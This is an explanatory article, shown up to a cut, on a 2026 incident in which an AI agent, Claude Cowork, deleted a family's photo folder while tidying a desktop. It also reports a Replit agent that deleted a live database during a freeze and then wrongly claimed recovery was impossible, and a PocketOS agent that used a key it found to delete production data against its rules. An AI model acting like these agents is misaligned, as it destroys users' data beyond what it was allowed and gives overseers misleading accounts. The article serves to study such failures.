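# The February 2026 Claude Cowork incident: an AI agent deletes a family's photos while organizing a computer

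## What was Claude Cowork in February 2026?

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for general office work. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, released an early version on 12 January 2026 to subscribers with Apple computers. A user gave Cowork access to a folder and typed a request in ordinary language, and Cowork then read, moved, renamed, created and sometimes deleted files to carry it out. In February, the investor Nick Davidov reported that Cowork had deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos while organizing his wife's desktop.

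### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as running commands or editing files. A language model only produces text, so on its own it can give good advice about a cluttered desktop, but the user has to do the cleaning. In an agent, some of the model's text consists of instructions, which a surrounding program executes before passing the results back to the model.

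The definition of "AI agent" is disputed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, sets four conditions for inclusion instead of adding another definition. A system must make consequential decisions without continuous user input, and it must break a high-level goal into smaller ones, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must also have write access to a computer with a choice of tools, and be able to handle vague instructions. A request like "Organize my desktop" draws on all four, because it leaves the steps to the agent and carrying them out changes files on the disk.

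According to the same survey, a chatbot mostly does damage through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do damage directly. If a chatbot recommends a bad command for clearing out a folder, somebody still has to type it, and may hesitate.

Agents work in a loop. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for programmers, describes three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action, and verifying results. The program surrounding the model sends it the user's request. The model writes a plan and a first command, and the program runs the command and returns the output. The model then reads the output and writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the user interrupts.

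*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes one such run on launch day. Willison, a programmer, pointed Cowork at a folder of blog drafts and asked which recent ones were still unpublished and closest to ready. The agent's first command listed the 46 text, Markdown and web files in the folder that had changed in the previous 90 days. The agent then read drafts, ran 44 searches of Willison's website to find out which had already appeared there, and recommended three. One recommendation was wrong because Willison had already published that text on a different site, which the searches did not cover. The mistake did no harm because the task involved only reading, but it illustrates how these systems go wrong. Each step depends on what the previous commands returned, so a gap in that information carries through to the result.

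*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in the month of the incident, reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. It also found that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

The listing command in Willison's run was a shell command, a typed instruction that the operating system carries out directly, without the safeguards of the graphical desktop. Programmers type such commands into a terminal, a text window that most office workers never open, but in Cowork the model wrote them.

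This means that the agent did not see the desktop as its owner does, as a screen with icons on it. In adocomplete's launch-day thread *Cowork* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called Flux159 thought Anthropic's promotional video could mislead people about this, because the agent was reading file names and types through ordinary file-management commands, not looking at pictures of the screen. Another commenter doubted this, since Claude Code takes screenshots when it operates a web browser. Willison's record supports Flux159's account for work on files.

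### How Cowork differed from a chat

Cowork worked on the user's original files, whereas in an ordinary conversation with Claude in a web browser, the user uploads files by hand and gets back text or perhaps a new document. In its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic compared using it to "leaving messages for a coworker." The user could hand over several tasks at once and add comments while the agent worked.

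In *What Claude Cowork Actually Does*, published on a Duke University site, Toback (2026) tested what Cowork added to Claude in a browser. Toback asked Cowork to extract the data from a purchasing-card receipt and produce a cover sheet for an expense report. Cowork ran a script, hit an error, corrected the script and delivered the finished files, all without Toback opening a terminal. Toback concluded that Claude in a browser would have written nearly the same script, but Cowork also ran it. This is a real gain for people who cannot program, though it also removes the step where a person has the script but has not yet run it.

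Cowork could read and change files in "connected folders", the folders on a computer that the user had allowed it to access. Anthropic promised that the agent could not read or edit anything the user had not explicitly opened to it. Access to a connected folder included its subfolders, so a user who connected the whole desktop also gave Cowork access to the folders on it.

Under the surface, Cowork was largely Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Customers had bought Claude Code to write software and then, by Anthropic's account, started using it for almost everything else, which prompted the company to build a version for people who do not program. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that the work took about a week and a half and that Claude Code itself did much of it. Anthropic wrote that the two products stood on "the very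 same foundations". Willison put it more bluntly: Cowork was regular Claude Code in a less intimidating interface, with the confinement of its file access already set up. (That confinement used a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one.)

Cowork worked in much the same way as Claude Code, but Anthropic aimed it at people who had no reason to know what a shell command was. A programmer who uses Claude Code has usually seen shell commands before and can read the one on the screen.

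In February 2026 Cowork ran on the user's own computer, and its commands took effect there. The app displayed a notice that tasks "run locally and aren't synced across devices". But the model ran on Anthropic's servers, so every turn of the loop needed an internet connection. Toback found this out when the connection dropped for a couple of minutes in the middle of a task. The session hung, and restarting the app and then the computer did not help. Cowork worked again only after Toback cleared the app's stored data.

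New tasks for individual subscribers have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026, according to the company's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The agent now reaches connected folders through the desktop app.

### Release

Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, meaning it was releasing the product early to learn what people would use it for and what needed improving. On 12 January 2026, only subscribers to Claude Max, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could get it, and only on Apple's Mac computers. Anthropic opened it to the $20-a-month Pro plan on 16 January and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, then released a Windows version on 10 February.

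On launch day, one commenter in the Hacker News thread took some comfort in the high price, reasoning that Max subscribers were likely to be at least semi-technical. Access widened beyond Max subscribers four days later.

### Tidying files as an advertised use

Organizing files was among the first uses Anthropic suggested for Cowork. The opening example in the launch post was to "re-organize your downloads by sorting and renaming each file". Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* also used the example of a messy downloads folder, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) mentioned cleaning up a desktop.

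Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*, a tutorial that predates the Windows version, suggested to newcomers, "Ask Cowork to organize your desktop." It explained that the agent would ask a few questions about grouping and then get to work. Another sample request was "Find identical photos and screenshots I can delete," so Anthropic expected people to let Cowork handle personal photos.

The most detailed advertisement was Anthropic's worked example, *Organize files across your desktop*. It is undated but names Opus 4.5, the model also used in Willison's launch-day session. Anthropic invited readers to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". The sample request asked the agent to evaluate the scattered files and organize them by their contents. In the sample result, the agent had sorted more than 180 items into five folders, one of which held 53 photos, and had merged some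 backup folders into the documents folder. It had also deleted three empty junk files and four empty folders, although the request hadn't mentioned deleting anything.

On launch day, a commenter named Imnimo pointed out that the user in Anthropic's demonstration video typed "Please help me organize my desktop" and that Claude went on to delete files. Another commenter, jen729w, observed that the desktop in the video had folders named "Documents", "Photos" and "Projects", although Anthropic's help page told users to keep sensitive files away from the agent.

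The advertised use did work for at least some people. In *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026), a Tech Brew reporter described having Cowork sort a chaotic desktop by file type in the first week. Cowork put screenshots, PDFs and Word documents into separate folders and left the existing folders alone. The reporter counted this among the jobs Cowork did best, but noted that Cowork could also delete files "if you're not careful". Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* still lists "Organize my Downloads folder by type and date" as an example.

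### What Anthropic promised and what it warned of

In the "Stay in control" section of the launch post, Anthropic said that Claude could access only connected folders and would "ask before taking any significant actions", so that the user could correct its course. The agent asks through a permission prompt, which lets the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. In January, Tech Brew's reporter met these prompts at nearly every step and found them understandable but cumbersome.

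What counted as significant was less clear. Anthropic wrote in the tutorial that Cowork asks permission before writing to a folder, which would cover almost any change. In the worked example, Anthropic promised only that Cowork would ask before deleting "anything that looks important", which left the model to judge what was important. Anthropic also advised users there to state what was always junk, because clearer rules would let Cowork do more "without checking in". A user could not have known in advance from these three promises which deletions Cowork would ask about.

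Directly after this assurance, Anthropic warned that Claude "can take potentially destructive actions (such as deleting local files) if it's ...". It advised users to give Claude very clear guidance about such actions, because there was always some chance that the model would misinterpret an instruction.

Imnimo objected that the condition "if it's instructed to" was unclear, because the agent in the company's own video had deleted files after a request to organize. A request to tidy up may imply throwing out rubbish, but if the condition includes such requests, the warning covers many ordinary tasks, and a user who never mentions deletion has no obvious reason to think that it applies. The sentence about misinterpretation was more useful, though the company only advised users to be clear and didn't explain what an unclear request might lead to.

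Anthropic also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Early reviewers focused on this danger. Willison's discussion of security is entirely about it, as is most of the argument at the top of the Hacker News thread. Reviewers paid less attention to the risk that the agent would mishandle an honest request. But the commenter jryio expected "many stories from parents, non-technical colleagues, and students" who had irreparably ruined their computers, because most operations on files, unlike changes to code, can't easily be undone.

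Others in the thread thought this overblown. bob1029 had given an OpenAI agent unrestricted access to a Windows command line, left it for a few hours and found nothing wrong afterward, and concluded that such an agent was "never going to do anything crazy". But a few hours without trouble on one machine are weak evidence about a rare failure, and Anthropic was about to put Cowork on a great many machines.

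## What happened to the photos, and how do we know?

Nick Davidov described the incident himself in a thread on the social network X on the evening of 6 February 2026, California time. Davidov is a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area and co-founder of the fund Davidovs Venture Collective (DVC). Cowork had been available for less than four weeks.

### Davidov's account

Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. After starting work, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, which programs such as Word create while a document is open, and Davidov granted it. The next thing he heard from Cowork was "oops", according to *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The article gives the fullest account of how the incident began, though in translation.

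A folder of family photos was gone. Davidov wrote that the agent had tried to rename something and accidentally deleted the "photos my wife made on her camera for the last 15 years". They included pictures of the children and their drawings, friends' weddings and the family's travels.

Davidov also posted a screenshot of Claude's explanation, which Landymore quoted in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, an article for the technology news site Futurism. The message began, "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important," and said the mistake happened while Claude was reorganizing the photos. A script (a short program) had run rm -rf, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or using the Trash. The script treated the folder as "a separate empty folder", but it was the family's existing "photos" directory and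 was full. Claude's message is the only published explanation of the technical cause, and a language model can be wrong about its own actions.

Davidov then looked for the files, and *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* (Bennett, 2026), an article on the entertainment site Dexerto, quoted his results. The photos were not in the Trash, because the agent had deleted them through the terminal. They were also not in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, which had "already synced the new file structure". Syncing keeps the copies on several devices identical, so a deletion on one is repeated on the others. Davidov's wife had no backups from Time Machine, the backup program that comes with every Mac. Disk-recovery software, which searches a drive for the remains of deleted files, found nothing.

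Davidov called Apple, and the support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature for retrieving files removed from iCloud Drive, which stores ordinary documents and folders. Apple keeps such files for 30 days. The files were coming back by the time Davidov wrote this part of the thread. "I'm now watching it load tens of thousands of files," he wrote, as quoted in *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that takes its title from his next sentence. Davidov later called his wife a saint for forgiving him before he knew how to get the photos back.

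Davidov ended by advising others to keep Cowork out of their actual file systems and away from anything "hard to repair". In the last line, he called Claude Code "not ready to go mainstream". He had been using Cowork, so the name was a slip, though an understandable one given how much the two products share.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about the event comes from this thread and the screenshot in it. There is no public log of the session, no public statement from Anthropic about the case, and no independent examination of the computer. The articles about it quote only Davidov and the message from Claude. Davidov is also the only source for Apple's role.

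The number of articles therefore adds little evidence. NDTV based its report of Sunday 8 February on the thread. Bennett, writing on 16 February, credited Futurism. Neil and Claude linked to the thread and to Futurism in *Fifteen Years in a Single Command*, an episode of a podcast about Claude. The story probably spread so widely because Cowork was already in the news that week. Landymore wrote that its release had set off a days-long stock-market panic.

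Still, there are decent reasons to believe the main events. Davidov was there, and he was describing an embarrassing mistake of his own. He was also unlikely to invent a story against AI agents, since, as dev.ua pointed out, he had told Business Insider a few months earlier that his fund had replaced its analysts with them. The details are plausible too, because a deletion through the terminal would leave nothing in the Trash, and deleting a folder that syncs to iCloud would remove it from iCloud as well. None of the coverage gives a reason to suspect a faked screenshot, though faking one is easy.

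The evidence is much weaker on what happened inside the session. Davidov saw a request for permission, an "oops" and an explanation. Without a log showing the commands in order and the exact text of the request he approved, we cannot establish which command removed the photos or whether it ran before or after the approved deletion of the Office files. His statement that the agent "tried renaming" begins with "Turns out", which suggests that he learned it afterward, perhaps from Claude's message. If so, the post and the screenshot are not independent evidence of the cause.

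Davidov's exact words are slightly uncertain because two versions of the NDTV report quote him differently. In one, he warns people not to let Claude "cowork into your actual file system". The other has "with" instead of "into", which makes the warning sound more like one about working together than one about access. Landymore and Bennett both have "into", so that is probably what he wrote. The differences don't change the story, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a single word of the quotation.

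### Where the reports differ

The most important disagreement is over who suggested deleting files. NDTV reported that Davidov had given the agent permission to organize the desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it deleted the photos "instead of cleaning up temporary files". This suggests that Davidov ordered a deletion and the agent deleted the wrong files. According to his own posts, he asked only for the desktop to be organized, and Cowork proposed the deletion. The photos then vanished during what he understood to be a renaming. On this account, Cowork may have deleted them in a separate step without asking permission. Nobody has reported whether it also deleted the temporary files.

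Early headlines inaccurately described a "developer" who had lost his wife's "life's work". Landymore and Bennett both called Davidov a developer, while NDTV and dev.ua identified him by his fund. The label matters because readers would expect a developer to know what rm -rf does. Futurism's headline exists in two versions. One ends with "Her Life's Work" and survives in Briefly's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, a summary on a news-aggregation site. The other ends with "Her Cherished Family Photos", which fits what Davidov described. Nothing in his quoted posts suggests that his wife took the pictures for a living. Landymore's "nearly two decades" also overstates the 15 years that Davidov gave.

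The computer was a Mac, although Landymore called it a PC. Davidov looked for the files in the Trash and mentioned Time Machine, which exists only on Macs. More decisively, the Windows version of Cowork did not come out until four days after the thread.

According to Davidov, his wife didn't have Time Machine, although NDTV reported that it "failed". The difference matters because NDTV's version would mean that the family lost its photos despite having a proper backup.

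NDTV put the number of photos at more than 15,000, and Neil and Claude repeated the figure, but it appears in none of the quotations from Davidov. It may have come from a part of the thread that nobody quoted, or from confusion with the 15 years. Davidov wrote of "tens of thousands of files", and Bennett reported that Davidov had saved almost 27,000. Both numbers could be right, because many cameras can save each picture as two files, and the iCloud feature may also have returned files that were not photos. But only the count of files goes back to Davidov, so "almost 27,000 files" is the figure to use, not 27,000 photos.

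Landymore wrote that iCloud could "restore to an earlier backup point", which sounds like returning a whole drive to its state on an earlier date. Davidov's first-hand account is more specific. He said Apple kept individual files for 30 days after they left iCloud Drive and let him retrieve them. Neil and Claude added that the feature saved the files "with days to spare", which implies the deadline was close. Nothing in Davidov's posts suggests this, and he seems to have written them the day it happened, in which case he had most of the 30 days left.

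Most of the photos were probably recovered, but no source confirms that all of them were. The files were still loading when Davidov described the call to Apple, and Bennett's later figure of 27,000 shows that a great many arrived. We don't know how many files were in the folder before the deletion, so we can't tell whether 27,000 was all of them. Nor has anyone reported that the family checked the restored folder for missing or damaged files. dev.ua reported that the photos "were saved", but it relied on the same thread.

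The coverage also leaves out which model was running. Landymore and Bennett called Cowork a model, but it is only the application. Opus 4.5, the model named in Anthropic's desktop example, is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Without knowing which model was running, it is hard to say whether a later one would have made the same mistake.

### The entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, also lists the case, as *Incident 1441*, and dates it 7 February 2026. That is probably the date of the thread rather than the deletion, which Davidov did not date. X encodes the time of posting in each post's number, and this post's number corresponds to 03:52 UTC on 7 February, or 7:52 p.m. on 6 February in California.

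The entry's title has Cowork "allegedly" deleting the folder. The entry lists Anthropic as the system's developer and Davidov as its deployer, the person who used it. Davidov, his wife and his family are listed among those harmed. The database classifies cases using an MIT scheme that divides AI risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. This case falls under "lack of capability or robustness", in the domain of safety failures and limitations. It is also labeled as caused mainly by the AI, unintentional, and occurring after the system's release.

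According to the entry, software assigned these labels. The category seems right for what Davidov described, which was an agent botching a job it was trying to do rather than a person using an AI system to do harm on purpose. The label naming the AI as the main cause deserves less weight, because it reflects how the available report presents the event, and nobody has investigated whether the fault lay with the model, the application's design or the way Davidov used it.

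The AI Incident Database's guide instructs editors to check that a report's title, author, date and text match the source. They are also supposed to check that the event is specific, that the harm would not have occurred without the AI, and that the harm amounts to more than "ordinary friction". These are sensible rules for keeping a catalogue, but an editor can follow all of them without learning whether the original story is true, so an entry in the database does not confirm it.

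The catalogue's entry is based only on NDTV's report and repeats its mistaken claim that Davidov asked for the temporary files to be deleted, but the editors did leave out the doubtful figure of 15,000 photos. The entry contains no response from Anthropic.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which reviews the 109 entries added from February to April, puts the case in a group of seven failures of agents and other workflow software. Atherton, who edited the database's entry on the case, Incident 1441, again wrote "allegedly" and described the database as a snapshot of "what has been reported in the public record". That record also includes Landymore's article, which has the text of Claude's message, and Bennett's, which has the count of recovered files, but neither is attached to the entry.

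## How can tidying a desktop delete a folder of photos?

The only direct evidence of the cause is Claude's message, quoted by Landymore, that a script had run `rm -rf` on what Claude took for "a separate empty folder". Davidov's summary, quoted by NDTV, adds that the agent "tried renaming". Nobody has published the script, so any fuller account of the deletion has to be inferred from these two remarks.

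If Claude's message is right, the command worked as designed, and the mistake was about which folder it would act on and what that folder contained.

### What rm -rf does

The command rm, short for "remove", deletes the files listed after it without moving them to the Trash. On its own, it cannot delete a folder. Adding the letter r, for "recursive", makes rm delete a folder and everything in it, including subfolders. The letter f, for "force", turns off requests for confirmation and the error message that rm would otherwise give when a listed file or folder doesn't exist. The Open Group (2024), the consortium that publishes the POSIX standard for such commands, gives the example of rm -Rf junk, which "removes the directory junk and all its contents, without prompting."

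Without the "force" option, a plain rm -r would probably still have deleted the photos without asking for confirmation. Under the POSIX rules, rm asks only if the user has added an option requesting it, or if the file is write-protected and the command's input comes from a terminal, where a person can type an answer. The family's photos were presumably ordinary files that their owner could change, and a script usually runs with nobody typing.

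According to the manual page for the Mac's version of the command, *RM(1)*, the option -I makes rm ask once before it deletes more than three files or a whole folder, which gives almost as much protection as asking about every file. Another option, -v, lists each file as rm deletes it. Neither helps much when an agent is running the commands, because the question would go to the agent's script instead of the owner, and the list would describe files that were already gone.

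The rm command will never delete a few things, such as the root of the file system, which contains everything else on the disk. It also won't delete the current folder or the one above it by their shorthand names, because people used to do this by accident with loosely written patterns. These protections don't cover a folder of family photos.

When rm succeeds, it normally prints nothing and returns a success code. An agent therefore gets the same result whether it deleted the right folder or the wrong one. Claude's "oops" probably followed a later step, such as listing the desktop and finding the folder missing, though no source describes that step.

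### Why tidying involves deleting

Where a person would tidy a desktop by dragging icons, a script uses a few commands: mkdir makes a folder, mv moves or renames files and folders, and rm or rmdir removes what is left over. In its worked example of a desktop cleanup, Anthropic wrote that Cowork reads through everything and "sorts it into a clean folder structure". This usually leaves some old folders empty, and most people would expect a tidy desktop not to have empty folders. Removing old folders is therefore a normal last step, and it is harmless if they really are empty.

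The model often writes the whole script before any of it runs, including the line that removes the old folder after earlier lines are supposed to have emptied it. If they haven't, `rm -rf` deletes whatever is still there.

Renaming a folder can run into the same problem. A single mv command is the simple way to do it, but a script can also create a folder with the new name, move the contents across and delete the old folder. That would explain Davidov's remark, since the renaming would then include a deletion.

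Renaming can destroy files even without a deletion command. In a bug report titled *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, posted on the forum of the AI programming tool Cursor, a Mac user described a script that gave hundreds of pictures the same new name, so each overwrote the one before. But Claude mentioned rm -rf in its message, so overwriting is a less likely explanation for the loss of the Davidovs' photos.

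### An illustration: one folder with two names

The following example shows how a sensible-looking script could produce what Claude described. It is an illustration, not the established cause.

By default, a Mac ignores capitalization when it looks up a file or folder. Apple explains in its developer documentation that FILE.TXT and file.TXT are the same name on a disk set up this way. The Eclectic Light Company (2021), a website about Macs, adds that the Mac's standard file system, APFS, still preserves the capitals. A folder saved as "photos" is therefore displayed that way, but a command that uses the name "Photos" opens it too.

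Suppose a desktop has a folder called "photos" with 27,000 files in it. The agent is sorting everything into folders called "Documents", "Projects" and "Photos", and it wants the old folder's name to match the others. It writes three commands:

```
mkdir -p Photos
mv photos/* Photos/
rm -rf photos
```

The mkdir command is supposed to create a new, empty folder. The Mac looks for "Photos", finds the existing folder and creates nothing. Normally mkdir would report an error, but the -p option makes it accept a folder that already exists. The script then continues as if there were two folders.

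The mv command is supposed to move every file from the old folder to the new one. Both names lead to the same place, so nothing moves. In a programmer's blog post, *APFS is case-sensitive on first write and case-insensitive afterwards*, renaming a single file to itself changed nothing and produced no error. Some versions of mv do report an error, but a shell script continues to its next line after an error unless its writer has told it to stop.

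The rm command, meant to remove the old folder once it was empty, deletes all 27,000 files still in it. The folder that the script treated as new is the same folder under another name, so neither name works afterward.

On a typical Linux computer, "Photos" and "photos" are different folders, so the same three lines would have renamed the folder and lost only the hidden files, if there were any. Cowork ran its shell commands in a Linux virtual machine, with the user's connected folders shared into it, so the model had some reason to write commands that assumed Linux's rules.

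Shared folders can break that expectation. The software company JDriven (2019) tested this with Docker, a program that can run Linux software on a Mac. The folder shared from the Mac still ignored capitalization in file names, while Linux's own folders did not. Schoenebeck, a developer of the virtual machine software QEMU, hit the same conflict in 2022 while installing Linux in a folder on a Mac. The installer failed with an error message when it tried to create an item called "PAM.7.gz" that pointed to "pam.7.gz", because the Mac treated the name as already taken. Neither case involved Cowork, whose method of sharing folders may behave differently.

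The example fits the little evidence there is, since it includes a folder that seems separate and empty, an attempted renaming, and an existing directory whose name Claude wrote as "photos", with a lowercase p. But a story that fits two short remarks is easy to construct, and nobody appears to have confirmed or rejected this one. The AI Incident Database mentions only "terminal commands". The software company Docker retold the incident in a blog post promoting its tool for confining agents, but didn't explain why the command reached the photos.

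Other explanations fit about as well. The script might have tested whether the folder was empty by counting the .jpg files at its top level, while the photos were in subfolders for each year. Or it might have run in a different folder from the one the model wrote it for, so that a short name like "photos" referred to the wrong folder.

In another recorded case, a name meant something other than what the agent intended. Docker describes a bug report from November 2025 in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell reads that symbol as the user's entire home folder. As in Claude's account of the photos, the agent was supposedly deleting something unimportant, but the name referred to important files.

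### Steps that would have stopped it

If the script did run rm -rf on a folder it wrongly treated as empty, using rmdir instead would have saved the photos, whatever caused the mistake. The rmdir command deletes only empty folders. If the last line of the example had been rmdir photos, the command would have failed with a "Directory not empty" error and left all 27,000 files in place.

Using rmdir is safer than having the script check that the folder is empty and then run rm -rf, because something could add files between the check and the deletion. The Open Group gives a similar reason for a newer option, rm -d, which also deletes a folder only when it is empty. But Macs often leave a hidden file called .DS_Store in a folder, so rmdir can fail to remove one that looks empty. That is annoying enough to push people toward rm -rf, and language models learn from the scripts people write.

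Counting the files in both folders before deleting the old one would also have worked. After a successful move, the old folder should contain no files and the new one 27,000. In the example, the count would be 27,000 under both names, a clear sign that something is wrong. A script that counted only the files in "Photos" would miss this, because 27,000 is the correct count for the new folder, and would go on to delete them.

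Better still, the script could avoid deleting anything. The same blog post recommends changing the capitals in a name by way of a temporary name, with `mv photos photos-tmp` and then `mv photos-tmp Photos`. If the script fails between the two commands, all the pictures are still in the folder under its temporary name. Running `mv photos Photos` directly is less dependable for folders, because `mv` can treat "Photos" as an existing destination and try to move the folder into itself.

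The company replied to the Cursor user's report by suggesting a dry run, in which the script prints every planned move without carrying it out. It also advised copying the folder first and checking that no two files would get the same new name. A dry run would have exposed the Cursor user's problem immediately, because hundreds of lines would have ended in the same file name. It would help much less in the capital-letter example, where every line would look correct to anyone who didn't know the Mac's rule.

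### What an agent can know about its own mistake

All of this relies on Claude's message, and some parts of an agent's account of its own error deserve more trust than others. Claude wrote that a script ran rm -rf on the photos directory. The commands and their results are usually still in the text that the model receives at each turn, so it can reread them before answering. Claude also wrote that the folder had seemed separate and empty. The model can reread that assumption too if it wrote it down at the time. Otherwise, it has to work out a plausible reason from the commands, much as an outsider would.

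An earlier accident shows the difference between knowing what an agent did and knowing why. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude had read the log and found a command that deleted three project folders and then "~/", the home folder. Anyone with the log can check this. Claude also said that the agent had included the home folder "accidentally", which the command alone cannot establish. Docker listed three possible reasons for the extra item in the same command, but wrote, "We don't know exactly why."

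In that message, Claude referred to "the Claude Code instance" as if it were a different instance, so the diagnosis probably came from a separate session. If so, the log was enough to find the mistake, and the session that made it had no special advantage in finding it.

By this standard, Claude's statement that rm -rf deleted the Davidovs' folder is fairly credible. Without the log, the "separate empty folder" is only a reasonable lead on the cause.

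### The Replit agent's false claim about recovery

An agent can also be wrong about the consequences of its mistake. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part".

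Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main point of the admission, that the agent had deleted data from the live database, and called this "unacceptable".

But Lemkin also wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The rollback then worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", and Masad said that the company had backups and a one-click restore. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a report quoted in a University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery.

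Other parts of the admission look doubtful too. The agent said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but according to the report quoted in the Alicante post, Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and had been working with the agent for nine days. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent scored the disaster at 95 out of 100 and explained that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The score was much too high, since Lemkin got the data back. A model trained on human writing can say it panicked whether or not anything like panic took place, because a person might well say the same after such a mistake.

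The agent's account was exaggerated as well as self-critical, and the self-criticism made it easier to trust. The exaggeration could have done further harm, because someone who believes that data is gone may stop looking for it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known more about these systems. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

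### The PocketOS agent's list of broken rules

The best-known admission of 2026 came from an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, the agent, the Cursor programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the company's software. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent hit a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting some storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage was tied to the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to the original data that the same command deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds. Some rental companies couldn't find the bookings of customers who were arriving to collect cars.

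The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," and added that it had run a destructive action without being asked and without understanding it first. Crane titled his post about the incident *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Much of this could be checked. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, so the agent could compare its commands with the rules and list the ones it had broken. Even "guessed instead of verifying" could be checked, because the log should show whether the agent looked up what the storage contained before deleting it. But the list of broken rules doesn't explain why they failed to stop the agent, which Crane would need to know to prevent a repeat.

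When users of a FreeBSD forum discussed Crane's post, one objected that a program predicting text could no more confess than a deck of tarot cards could. Another replied that "confess" was a fair description because the system had listed the rules it had broken. Both have a point, but they disagree mostly about a word. The list is useful if it matches the log, whether or not it counts as a confession.

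Live Science warned that models can be sycophantic, tending to produce what the user seems to want. An angry user who asks for an explanation after a disaster may want an apology and an admission of total fault. A model that gives that answer could easily overstate how clearly the agent had "known" it was breaking the rules.

People can also be too pessimistic about recovery. Crane wrote that the backups were gone and began rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups separate from those its users can see. As in the Replit case, it is worth asking the company that stored the data whether it can be recovered, no matter who says it is gone for good.

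### Experiments on models' explanations

Researchers have compared models' accounts of themselves with what happened inside the models. The results are good grounds for caution about the reasons a model gives.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method people learn in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens, rather than the method it had used.

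In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations given after an accident. Still, if the notes a model writes while working leave out something that influenced it, rereading them later won't reveal that influence.

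An experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to Davidov's situation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also planted the corresponding concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intentional and could even give a reason for choosing it. The model's answer evidently depended on that internal activity, so these reports aren't pure invention, but the intention was planted and the model made up the reason to fit it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

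These tasks were artificial, and the models are now old. Newer models may do better. None of the experiments tested an agent's explanation of a long session of file commands, where the record contains much more evidence than an arithmetic problem does. But the experiments show that a model's fluent, plausible explanation can be wrong even when the model has no obvious incentive to mislead.

### What the prompt admission achieved

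Claude's message was useful to the Davidovs even if its explanation was partly wrong. In dev.ua's account, the agent said "oops" during the job, and nothing suggests that Davidov had noticed the loss first or had to press for an answer. The Replit and PocketOS agents gave their explanations when their users questioned them.

The message also included the name of the missing folder and the command that had removed it, so Davidov knew what to look for.

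Most importantly, he found out in time. In its desktop example, Anthropic promises the user "a summary of what went where", and a summary that left out the photos could have hidden the loss for weeks. Few families look through 15 years of pictures every month, and Apple keeps files removed from iCloud Drive for only 30 days.

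## Why were the photos not in the Trash, and how did iCloud return them?

Davidov's searches of the Trash, iCloud, Time Machine and the disk itself each failed for a different reason. The photos came back because Apple's servers still had the deleted files.

### The Trash

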